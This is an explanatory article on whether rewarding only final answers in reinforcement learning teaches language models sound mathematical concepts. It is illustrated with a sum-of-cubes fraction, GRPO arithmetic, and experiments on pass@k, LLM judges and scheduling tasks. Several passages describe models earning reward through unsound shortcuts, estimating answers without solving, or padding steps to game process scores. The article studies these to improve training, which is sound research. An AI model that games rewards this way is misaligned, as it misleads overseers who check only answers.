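# Does rewarding only the final answer teach language models the right mathematical concepts?

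## How answer rewards and step rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use this method heavily to improve their models' mathematics. Usually, the model writes out a solution and a program compares the final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps that led to the answer.

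Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORE* that rewarding only the final answer is too coarse to specify which concept a solution should use, so models get better at reusing patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) take roughly the opposite view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding the answer tends to favour sound reasoning too. The dispute matters for overseeing AI systems because people who check only the answers can approve reasoning that will fail on other problems.

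Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later training into three kinds: developers teach the model to follow instructions, tune it to human preferences, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a method that adapts learning from human preferences by replacing the trained reward model with a verification function, a program that checks the output. For mathematics, the function compares the model's answer with the correct one. "Base model" below means the model before reinforcement learning.

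### One fraction, two ways to simplify it

Take this problem: simplify (37³ + 13³) / (37³ + 24³).

Solution A uses the sum-of-cubes identity, a³ + b³ = (a + b)(a² − ab + b²). The numerator becomes 50 × 1,057 and the denominator becomes 61 × 1,057. The 1,057 cancels, leaving 50/61.

Solution B strikes out the exponents, as if they were a common factor, and gets (37 + 13) / (37 + 24) = 50/61.

Both answers are correct, but striking out exponents isn't valid in general. It works here because 13 + 24 = 37, which makes the two leftover factors equal. With 12 in place of 13, the identity still leads to the true value, about 0.812, but striking out the exponents gives 49/61, about 0.803.

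Solution B is a false positive, a solution with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a trained model's false positives into types and found that numerical coincidence, as in Solution B, was a common one. Their example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another type includes dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when the answer is still correct because x turns out to be 2.

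An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It gives both solutions 1.

A *process reward* depends on the reasoning. Usually a second trained model, called a process reward model, scores each step of the solution. An accurate model would give 1 to each of the three steps in Solution A (factor the top, factor the bottom, cancel). Of the two steps in Solution B, it would give 0 to striking out the exponents and 1 to the additions that follow, because the additions themselves are correct. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the process reward as the sum of the step scores, so Solution A gets 3 and Solution B gets 1. Taking the lowest step score instead would give them 1 and 0, which is closer to how a mathematician would mark them.

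A *rubric reward* scores the whole solution against written criteria, usually specific to the problem. In the version described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults. A judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights marked yes divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for the fraction gives 4 points for factoring both sums with the identity, 3 for showing a common factor before cancelling it and 3 for the answer 50/61, and deducts 2 for crossing out exponents. Solution A scores 10/10, or 1. Solution B scores (3 − 2)/10, or 0.1.

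A third solution, C, multiplies everything out to get 52,850/64,477, then divides both numbers by 1,057 to get 50/61. This is laborious but valid. An outcome reward gives it 1, and a process reward should give each of its steps 1. The rubric gives it only 0.6 because it never uses the identity. Whether that is a defect depends on the rubric's purpose. Mang and colleagues write their rubrics to accept any valid route, so they would consider the lower score a defect. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a type of rubric item that credits a valid alternative approach, alongside items for recommended steps, common mistakes and the expected answer. A developer who wants the model to learn the identity in particular would keep the 0.6. So "rewarding the reasoning" can mean rewarding validity or rewarding a chosen concept, depending on how the rubric is worded.

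*VeriGate* (2026) describes a tradeoff between the two kinds of reward. An outcome reward is reliable and hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A process reward model does, but it is also a trained model that makes errors, and the model being trained on its scores can learn to exploit those errors.

### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software randomly draws one using those probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same problem may produce different solutions. Each complete solution sampled in training is called a *rollout*.

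The trainer scores the rollouts and then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens of good rollouts become more likely and the tokens of bad ones less likely. This adjustment is called a "policy update" because the model being trained is called the "policy". The trainer must judge a rollout relative to the problem's difficulty, since a correct answer to a hard problem is more informative than one to a problem the model always solves.

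*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that much of the later work uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method, PPO, trains an additional model of similar size just to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. Each rollout then gets an *advantage*:

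advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 for the correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. Their squares average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the correct rollout an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero.

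With two right answers out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every deviation from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates. They also discuss Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so that one right answer out of four would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. The division changes how much weight easy and hard problems get, but not which rollouts the update favours.

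Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and this is the feature of GRPO that matters most for concepts. The log-probability of a whole solution is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the same advantage multiplies each term.

Suppose the four rollouts on the fraction are Solution B, two failed attempts, and a Solution D that factors both sums correctly with the identity but then adds 37 and 13 to get 40. Only B has the right answer, so each of its tokens gets +1.73, including those that strike out the exponents. Every token of D gets −0.58, even in the correct factoring. An update on this group makes the invalid step of striking out exponents more likely and the correct use of the identity less likely.

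One group proves little, but training covers thousands of problems, and a step that helps will appear in right rollouts more often than in wrong ones. Bay and Yearick make this fairly precise. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a simplified GRPO update on one problem points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one, and its length is the group's standard deviation. So an outcome reward strengthens whatever distinguishes right rollouts from wrong ones on the problems in the training set. If most of those problems happened to be fractions where striking out exponents works, the model would do it more often. On an ordinary mix of fractions, striking out exponents would usually produce wrong answers, and the habit would fade. If a group contains A, B and two wrong attempts, A and B both get +1, so the reward favors neither over the other.

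Step scores can break that tie. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that uses them. It normalizes each step score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. In a group of just A and B, the five step scores are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, so a good step gets a normalized score of +0.5 and the bad one gets −2. The tokens that strike out the exponents in B get −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, while the harmless addition after them gets +0.5. In Solution A, the tokens in the three steps get +1.5, +1 and +0.5. The first step of A gets more than the last only because more good steps follow it, which suggests that a model could game the sum by writing more steps.

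### Four questions that a score can run together

Gao and colleagues define conceptual reasoning as identifying the right concept and applying it in the solution, and they contrast it with procedural pattern matching. Here, *concept use* similarly means choosing the definition, theorem or method that the problem needs and applying it correctly. *Pattern reuse* means applying a familiar template because of surface cues, whether or not its conditions hold. Solution B is a clear example of pattern reuse, since cancelling is a familiar step with fractions.

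To test for concept use, an experimenter must decide before reading any solutions which concept the problem calls for and under what conditions it applies. A solution passes if it uses that concept, the conditions hold, and the application is correct. The written solution is not conclusive, since a model can name a theorem and still get its answer some other way, so a second check is to change the problem. Some changes alter only the surface and keep the concept, and the model should perform as well after them. Gao and colleagues make this kind of change by shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions. Other changes keep the surface but remove the condition that made a trick work, as changing 13 to 12 does.

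That makes four separate questions about any solution, and the four solutions to the fraction answer them differently.

| Solution | Is the answer right? | Is the derivation valid? | Does it use the intended concept? | Does the method survive changing 13 to 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sum-of-cubes identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: strikes out exponents | Yes | No | No | No |
| C: multiplies everything out | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
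| D: identity, then 37 + 13 = 40 | No | No | Yes | Yes, without the slip |

Solution C shows that a method can produce a valid derivation, and even carry over to changed problems, without using the intended concept. How far it carries over depends on the change. Multiplying out works for any whole numbers of moderate size, but it is impractical with pencil and paper if the numbers have two hundred digits. A claim that a model "generalizes" is therefore always about a particular set of changes.

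### Counting solved problems, with and without the reasoning

Researchers usually report results as *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions has the correct answer. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems a model can answer correctly given many tries. *Verified pass@k*, a term used by Mang and colleagues, counts a problem only if at least one solution has both the correct answer and sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues call their version CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the written reasoning before the answer.

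Both have the same formula. Sample n solutions to a problem, of which c count as successes. The chance that a random choice of k of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Say a model writes eight solutions, four have the right answer, and only one of those four is sound. For k = 2, pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, about 0.79. Verified pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 0.25. Wen and colleagues also track the share of right answers that rest on correct reasoning, which here is one in four.

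At this scale, another language model judges which solutions are sound. Mang and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and report an F1 score of 0.90 against human experts (F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms; 1 is perfect). Wen and colleagues run a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, several times on each solution. They report separate results for counting a solution as sound if at least one run, most runs, or all runs approve it.

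The choice of rule matters more as k grows, because a single mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of passing each flawed solution, it has a more than 99% chance of passing at least one in a set of a hundred. Requiring all runs to approve reduces that risk but also rejects some sound solutions.

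## What a correct answer reveals about the reasoning behind it

Gao and colleagues object that a score at the end of a solution doesn't show which concept the problem requires, where in the argument it should enter, or how the later steps depend on it. In the fraction problem, a reward of 1 doesn't show that the solution needs the sum-of-cubes identity, or that the identity has to be applied before any cancelling because factoring produces the common factor. Gao and colleagues accept that such a reward can improve the way a model searches for answers, but they worry that a model can often solve exercises from format, keywords and familiar sequences of steps, and so be rewarded without using the concept.

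One bit of reward can't identify the method behind a single solution, but training combines the rewards from many solutions. If one method is right 90% of the time and another 80%, a couple of hundred solutions from each are usually enough to tell which is right more often. If both are right equally often on the training problems, no number of solutions will separate them. How much harm a coarse reward does therefore depends on how often unsound methods reach right answers, and Wen and colleagues base their reply on this.

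### Why answer rewards favour sound reasoning on average

Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. For a given problem, let p be the share of the model's rollouts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound rollout ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. (α can fall short of 1 if, say, the model miscopies its result.)

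The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues justify by the logical habits a model picks up from its enormous training text. The second is that each group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to settle at their expected values.

The average reward is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of rollout gives

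sound: α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

unsound: β − μ = −p(α − β)

GRPO divides both by the standard deviation σ, which is √(μ(1 − μ)) for rewards of 0 and 1. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change their signs, so if α exceeds β, sound rollouts have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that in that case p keeps rising during training.

The table below illustrates the size of the effect with invented numbers, not figures from Wen and colleagues. In each row, 20% of the rollouts are sound.

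| α | β | Average reward | Advantage of sound rollouts | Advantage of unsound rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | +0.97 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

In the first row, the ideal case, the answer is a perfect test of the reasoning. In the second, unsound reasoning reaches the right answer three times in ten, and training favours sound reasoning about half as strongly. The third row could describe a problem whose answer the model has memorised, so that it writes the right number after almost any derivation. Training discourages sound reasoning in this case because it does slightly worse than unsound reasoning.

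These are averages, and an update on a single small group can still go the wrong way, as it did with Solution D.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β for every problem. They write that biases from earlier training can happen to produce right answers, and the reward may then reinforce incorrect reasoning. They suggest that human feedback or examples from another model may be necessary in such cases.

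A more basic limit is that the proof isn't specific to soundness. The same algebra works for any trait, provided that rollouts with the trait are right more often. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "correct versus incorrect" with "long versus short" to explain why models write longer solutions as training proceeds, and they suggest that this could be the root of "overthinking" on simple problems. As in Bay and Yearick's result, the reward favours whatever tends to accompany right answers, which usually includes sound reasoning but might also include a good shortcut.

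### A shortcut inside the average

The theorem puts all unsound reasoning into one group, but some unsound reasoning is much more successful than the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's rollouts on some set of problems divide as follows:

| Reasoning | Share of rollouts | How often right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right concept | 20% | 90% | +0.92 |
| Shortcut | 30% | 80% | +0.71 |
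| Poor reasoning | 50% | 5% | −0.79 |

The average reward is 0.445, with a standard deviation of about 0.497. Together, the two unsound groups are right 33% of the time, far below 90%, so the theorem's assumption holds. Its conclusion also holds, since the average advantage of unsound rollouts is −0.23. But the shortcut still has a large positive advantage because its reward is above the average, which the poor reasoning lowers, so an update makes the shortcut more likely.

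Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, analyses long training runs by treating a model as a mixture of strategies shared across all problems. Liu proves that an idealised update multiplies each strategy's initial share by exp(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ is the amount of training so far, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. GRPO stays close to this path.

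In the example, the shortcut would climb from 30% of rollouts to about 48%, while poor reasoning would fall to 6%. The shortcut would then lose share to the right concept, but slowly, because the two differ by only ten points of accuracy. Falling back to 30% would take about 3.6 times as much training as reaching the peak did. If the shortcut were exactly as accurate as the right concept on the training problems, it would never fall back. The two would keep their original ratio, with the shortcut settling at 60% and the right concept at 40%.

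In this model, an answer reward selects the intended method if that method is the most accurate one on the training set and training lasts long enough. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off may stop too early, because accuracy is already 80% when the shortcut is most common and can never exceed 90%.

### Base models with many tries

Experiments on real models have mostly addressed the question indirectly, by testing whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. Most of the trained models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an openly released collection of models trained using GRPO with an answer-only reward. The base models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7,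 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

In a training run of their own, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

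| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues emphasise the fall in pass@256, but their pass@1 results are at least as informative about whether the model learned concepts. Up to step 150, pass@1 improved about equally on training problems and new ones. After that, it rose another 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones. Recalling answers and using narrow tricks would produce that pattern, but so could becoming fluent in valid methods that happen to suit the training set.

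Yue and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the final answer makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already write, but adds no new kinds of reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions consistently solved more problems than its base model.

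A base model given enough tries will sometimes be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions themselves. For the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with accuracy below 5%, they looked for at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any reasoning. The base model then had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also found the same crossovers in programming, where a lucky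 guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

The hand checks are careful but small. They show that a base model can use sound reasoning to solve problems it rarely gets right, but they don't measure how many of its correct answers come from sound reasoning, because a problem passed the check if just one solution was sound.

### Scoring the reasoning as well

Wen and colleagues argued that luck was distorting the comparison on a much larger scale. They sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-32B and from DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They scored the solutions by both pass@k and the stricter CoT-Pass@K.

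On pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had also found. When the reasoning had to be sound as well as the answer correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was especially wide on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised them.

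The other three benchmarks gave weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the difference was small because the base model soon solved most problems soundly, either because they were easy or because it had seen them before. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva having many physics problems and free-form answers, while the DAPO training set had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for better reasoning still comes from 60 problems in one style of competition.

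In one example, a base model got the right answer by accident. It was given rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin, and had to find the largest number that is below the squared length of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would have led to 960. It then put a corner at the wrong distance from the centre, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

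Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see when sound reasoning appears. On the 17,000 training problems, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps, and the stricter score on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps. The rise on the training problems is the most direct support for their theorem, because that is where the theorem predicts a change.

By step 180 of the same run, the model was answering most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a problem's group is correct, the reward can no longer remove the remaining flaws in the solutions.

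In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wen and colleagues extended their claim to programming as well as mathematics.

The findings of Wen and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues. If a base model has at least one sound solution to most of the hard problems it solves, the stricter score should still count those problems as solved at large k, and the trained model's lead should shrink. The two groups used different models, and DAPO-Qwen-32B had much more effective training than the SimpleRL-Zoo models. But Yue and colleagues also read the solutions themselves, while Wen and colleagues relied on a language model to judge them.

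### What the model judge notices

The judge model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, evaluated each solution three times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly robust. It flagged the square in the rhombus problem.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge more systematically. They took 720 solutions with correct answers, all written by newer Qwen models, and damaged them in controlled ways. They gave the damaged solutions to two larger models and to Wen and colleagues' judge, which had its original instructions plus two lines about language. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted by majority vote.

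| Solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer still right | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer changed, now wrong | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| The same wrong answer inserted throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer. They reacted less strongly when the solution had been altered to agree with the wrong answer, even though that alteration damages more of the mathematics. The original judge accepted most solutions even when the answer was wrong. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning but keeping the answer lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

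This is a serious problem for any claim that the judge verifies reasoning step by step, but it doesn't show that Wen and colleagues' result is wrong. If the judge had passed everything, the two scores would have been identical and the base model would have kept its advantage at large k, so it must have repeatedly rejected the base model's solutions. A single altered digit in a long solution is also a much subtler flaw than treating every rhombus as a square, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps. The judge may have detected bad mathematics, or it may have preferred the fuller and tidier solutions that trained models write.

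Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the effect of the stricter score depended on the solver. For models from the Qwen2.5 family, which Wen and colleagues used, requiring approved reasoning lowered the score at k = 64 by 19.7 points on average. That figure was the same to within two points across four judges, including the original one. For newer models, all with at most 9 billion parameters, the requirement lowered the score by 4.1 points. The stricter score therefore adds little to ordinary pass@k for such models. The small gap is poor evidence that their reasoning is sound, however, because the judges miss some kinds of errors.

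Even a perfect reader would see only the written reasoning, not whether the answer depended on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether the reasoning matters to the answer. Across a range of tasks, gains in accuracy showed no significant correlation with how strongly the answer depended on the reasoning, but they did correlate with how far the reasoning was sufficient to support the answer. On tasks where both measures ended up low, models that learned to answer directly improved almost as much as those that wrote out their reasoning. At least on tasks of that kind, a sound derivation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the model used the right concepts.

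### Problems that training makes harder

Later work has questioned whether these crossovers are real. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tests all values of k together and accepts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at a larger one.

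Yang applied this to four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. All four curves appeared to cross, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the smaller Qwen model met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. The other crossovers could still be real, because by Yang's calculations tests of this size often miss a small loss.

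The limit on solution length also matters. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B. There was no crossover at that limit, but there was a statistically supported one at 32,000 tokens, where the base model could usually finish.

Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems outside DeepScaleR's training set. DeepScaleR-1.5B gained 7.6 points over its base model at k = 1 and lost 2.0 at k = 128. ProRL-1.5B, another trained version of the same base model, gained 11.4 and lost 2.1. Two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, showed no supported loss. So the crossover occurs in some models, but it is smaller and less widespread than the early curves suggested.

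Training improved performance on hard problems on average. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but that became practically unsolvable after training. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the number of correct attempts rose to 105 on one problem and fell to zero on the other. On such lost problems, the trained model almost always finished its solution and gave the same wrong answer. Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens from a base-model solution that had reached the right answer, but it still went wrong most of the time.

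Other researchers describe the split similarly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the crossover to polarisation, in which the chance of solving some problems rises towards certainty while the chance of solving others falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to training on limited samples, which can lead a model to settle on the wrong one of two competing kinds of solution.

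The totals also appear to hide some gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that the trained model can solve some problems the base model couldn't, but loses the ability to solve others. Updates from only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates from easier groups could lower it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training can widen it.

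Liu's model suggests how rewarding right answers could teach a language model to be consistently wrong. A method that does well on most training problems becomes more common on all problems, including those where it fails. Liu proves that a crossover must follow if each method is the only way to solve some of the problems and the hardest problems can be solved only by methods whose overall success is below average. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve accuracy without any such loss.

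In the fraction problem, suppose that striking out the exponents happens to work on 90% of a set of fractions, and that the model does it correctly 95% of the time because it is easy. The identity works on all of the fractions, but the model applies it correctly only 80% of the time. Across the whole set, striking out gives the right answer 85.5% of the time and the identity 80%, so rewarding only the final answer favours striking out.

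Suppose the model uses each method half the time at first, but by the end of training strikes out in 99% of its attempts. Pass@1 rises from 83% to 85%. Pass@32 falls from nearly 100% to 92%, because the model has almost stopped using the identity, the only method that works on the remaining tenth of the fractions. If striking out failed on more than about 16% of the set, the identity would have the higher average, and the same reward would favour it instead.

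## Scheduling and subsequence problems with a known right method

Most mathematics problems can be solved by several valid methods, so someone has to read a solution to find out which one it used. Alam and Rastogi (2025) reduced this difficulty by training a model on two kinds of computer science problem, each with a standard textbook method. They kept only problems with exactly one best solution, so a program could check the whole solution as well as the final number. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions.

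### The two tasks

Activity scheduling asks for the largest set of activities that don't overlap. An activity may start at the moment another ends. Here is a small example:

| Activity | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:45 | 12:00 |
| 2 | 09:00 | 10:30 |
| 3 | 12:15 | 13:30 |
| 4 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| 5 | 11:30 | 13:00 |

The standard method sorts the activities by finish time, which gives 2, 4, 1, 5, 3. It then goes through them in that order and takes each activity that doesn't start before the last chosen one has finished. It takes 2, skips 4, takes 1, skips 5 and takes 3. The answer is three activities, listed as 2, 1, 3.

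This works because the activity that finishes first leaves the most time for the others. In any best schedule, you can replace the first activity with the one that finishes earliest without causing an overlap. Other sensible-looking rules fail. For example, taking the shortest activity first would pick activity 4, which rules out activities 1 and 2 and leaves a schedule of only two activities.

The other task is to find the longest increasing subsequence: the longest set of numbers that increase from left to right, skipping as many numbers as necessary. For example:

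| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Longest subsequence ending here | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The standard method is dynamic programming, which builds the solution from the solutions to smaller problems. It fills in the bottom row from left to right. Each number's entry is one more than the largest entry of any smaller number before it, or 1 if there is none. The smaller numbers before 50 are 30, 40 and 10, and their largest entry is 2, so 50 gets 3. Tracing back from there gives 30, 40 and 50, which are in rows 1, 3 and 5. A cruder rule, taking every number that is larger than the last one taken, would take 30 and 80 and then stop because no later number is larger than 80.

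Alam and Rastogi generated problems with 5 to 16 rows and discarded any with a tie for the best solution. In their prompts, they asked for the list of chosen rows and its length. The example prompts also include a hint that names the right method.

### Rewarding only the number

The answer-only reward was

reward = 1 if the stated number is correct, 0 otherwise

so the list of rows had no effect on it. To measure progress, Alam and Rastogi used self-consistency, which takes the most common response among many samples (up to 256 here) and counts how often it is correct.

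On scheduling, self-consistency for the exact list rose from 0.004 to about 0.34. Rewarding the number thus also produced many more correct lists, which gives some support to Wen and colleagues' argument. However, part of the rise may reflect better ordering rather than better choices of activities. The prompt required the list to be in order of finish time, so a model that chose the right activities but listed them as 1, 2, 3 would not have matched the correct list.

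The model still got about two-thirds of the lists wrong, and it could get the number right without working out a schedule. In the example above, the activities span 270 minutes and last 78 minutes on average. Dividing 270 by 78 gives about 3.5, which rounds down to the correct answer, 3.

On subsequences, the model soon dropped most of its written reasoning. Its numerical answers improved, but its exact lists remained weak. When Alam and Rastogi added a reward for format to the reward for the number, the responses stayed about as long as the base model's. Nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model didn't work through the code step by step to get its answer. These longer responses looked more like reasoning, but they were about as accurate as the short ones, for both numbers and lists.

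Alam and Rastogi also found no significant difference in performance on either task between test prompts with and without the hint naming the method. The difficulty may therefore be more in carrying out the method than in recalling it. There are many chances to make a mistake when sorting 16 finish times or filling in 16 table entries, so a wrong list could come from an error in applying the right method, as in Solution D to the fraction problem.

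### Predicting the model's answers

To find out how the trained model arrived at its answers, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict them from simple features of each sequence, such as its length, its average, how often a number was larger than the one before, and the length of its longest unbroken rise. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They then tested the forest on sequences it had not been trained on.

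The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It was at least 0.74 for the trained models and about zero for the base model, so training made the answers depend on the sequence in a regular way. Alam and Rastogi take this as a sign that the model learned heuristics, rough rules that estimate the length without finding the subsequence.

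That is plausible, but the regression can't establish it. A model that used dynamic programming perfectly would also give answers that depend only on the sequence, and a good regression could predict many of them. Some of the features are approximate solutions. One is the length found by a search that keeps only three candidate subsequences at a time. With at most 16 numbers, this will often be the true length. The weak lists and the missing written work are better evidence for heuristics than R² is. A sharper test would use pairs of sequences that look alike on the simple features but have different true lengths, and check whether the model's answers differ.

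### Rewarding the whole list

Alam and Rastogi also trained the model with a stricter reward:

reward = 1 if the list of rows is exactly right, 0 otherwise

Self-consistency for exact lists reached about 0.72 on scheduling and 0.42 on subsequences. The model could therefore learn to produce many more correct lists than it did under the answer-only reward.

This is still an outcome reward, but a list is much harder to get right by estimating than a number. A model that correctly estimates that the answer contains 5 of the 12 rows still has 792 ways to choose them.

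Wen and colleagues' formula shows why this matters. In an invented example, half of the rollouts on a subsequence problem use dynamic programming and the other half estimate the answer. Dynamic programming often gives the wrong answer because the model makes mistakes carrying it out.

| Method | Right number | Advantage if the number is rewarded | Right list | Advantage if the list is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
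| Dynamic programming | 40% | −0.10 | 40% | +0.47 |
| Estimating | 50% | +0.10 | 2% | −0.47 |

Rewarding the number favours estimating, because a good estimate is right more often than a clumsy attempt at dynamic programming. Rewarding the list favours dynamic programming instead. If a model was already reliable at dynamic programming, either reward would favour that method, so rewarding the number can push a weak model towards estimating and a strong one towards dynamic programming.

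A correct list proves that the model found the solution and didn't only estimate its size. It doesn't prove that the model used the textbook method, because with only a few rows the model could try combinations until one works.

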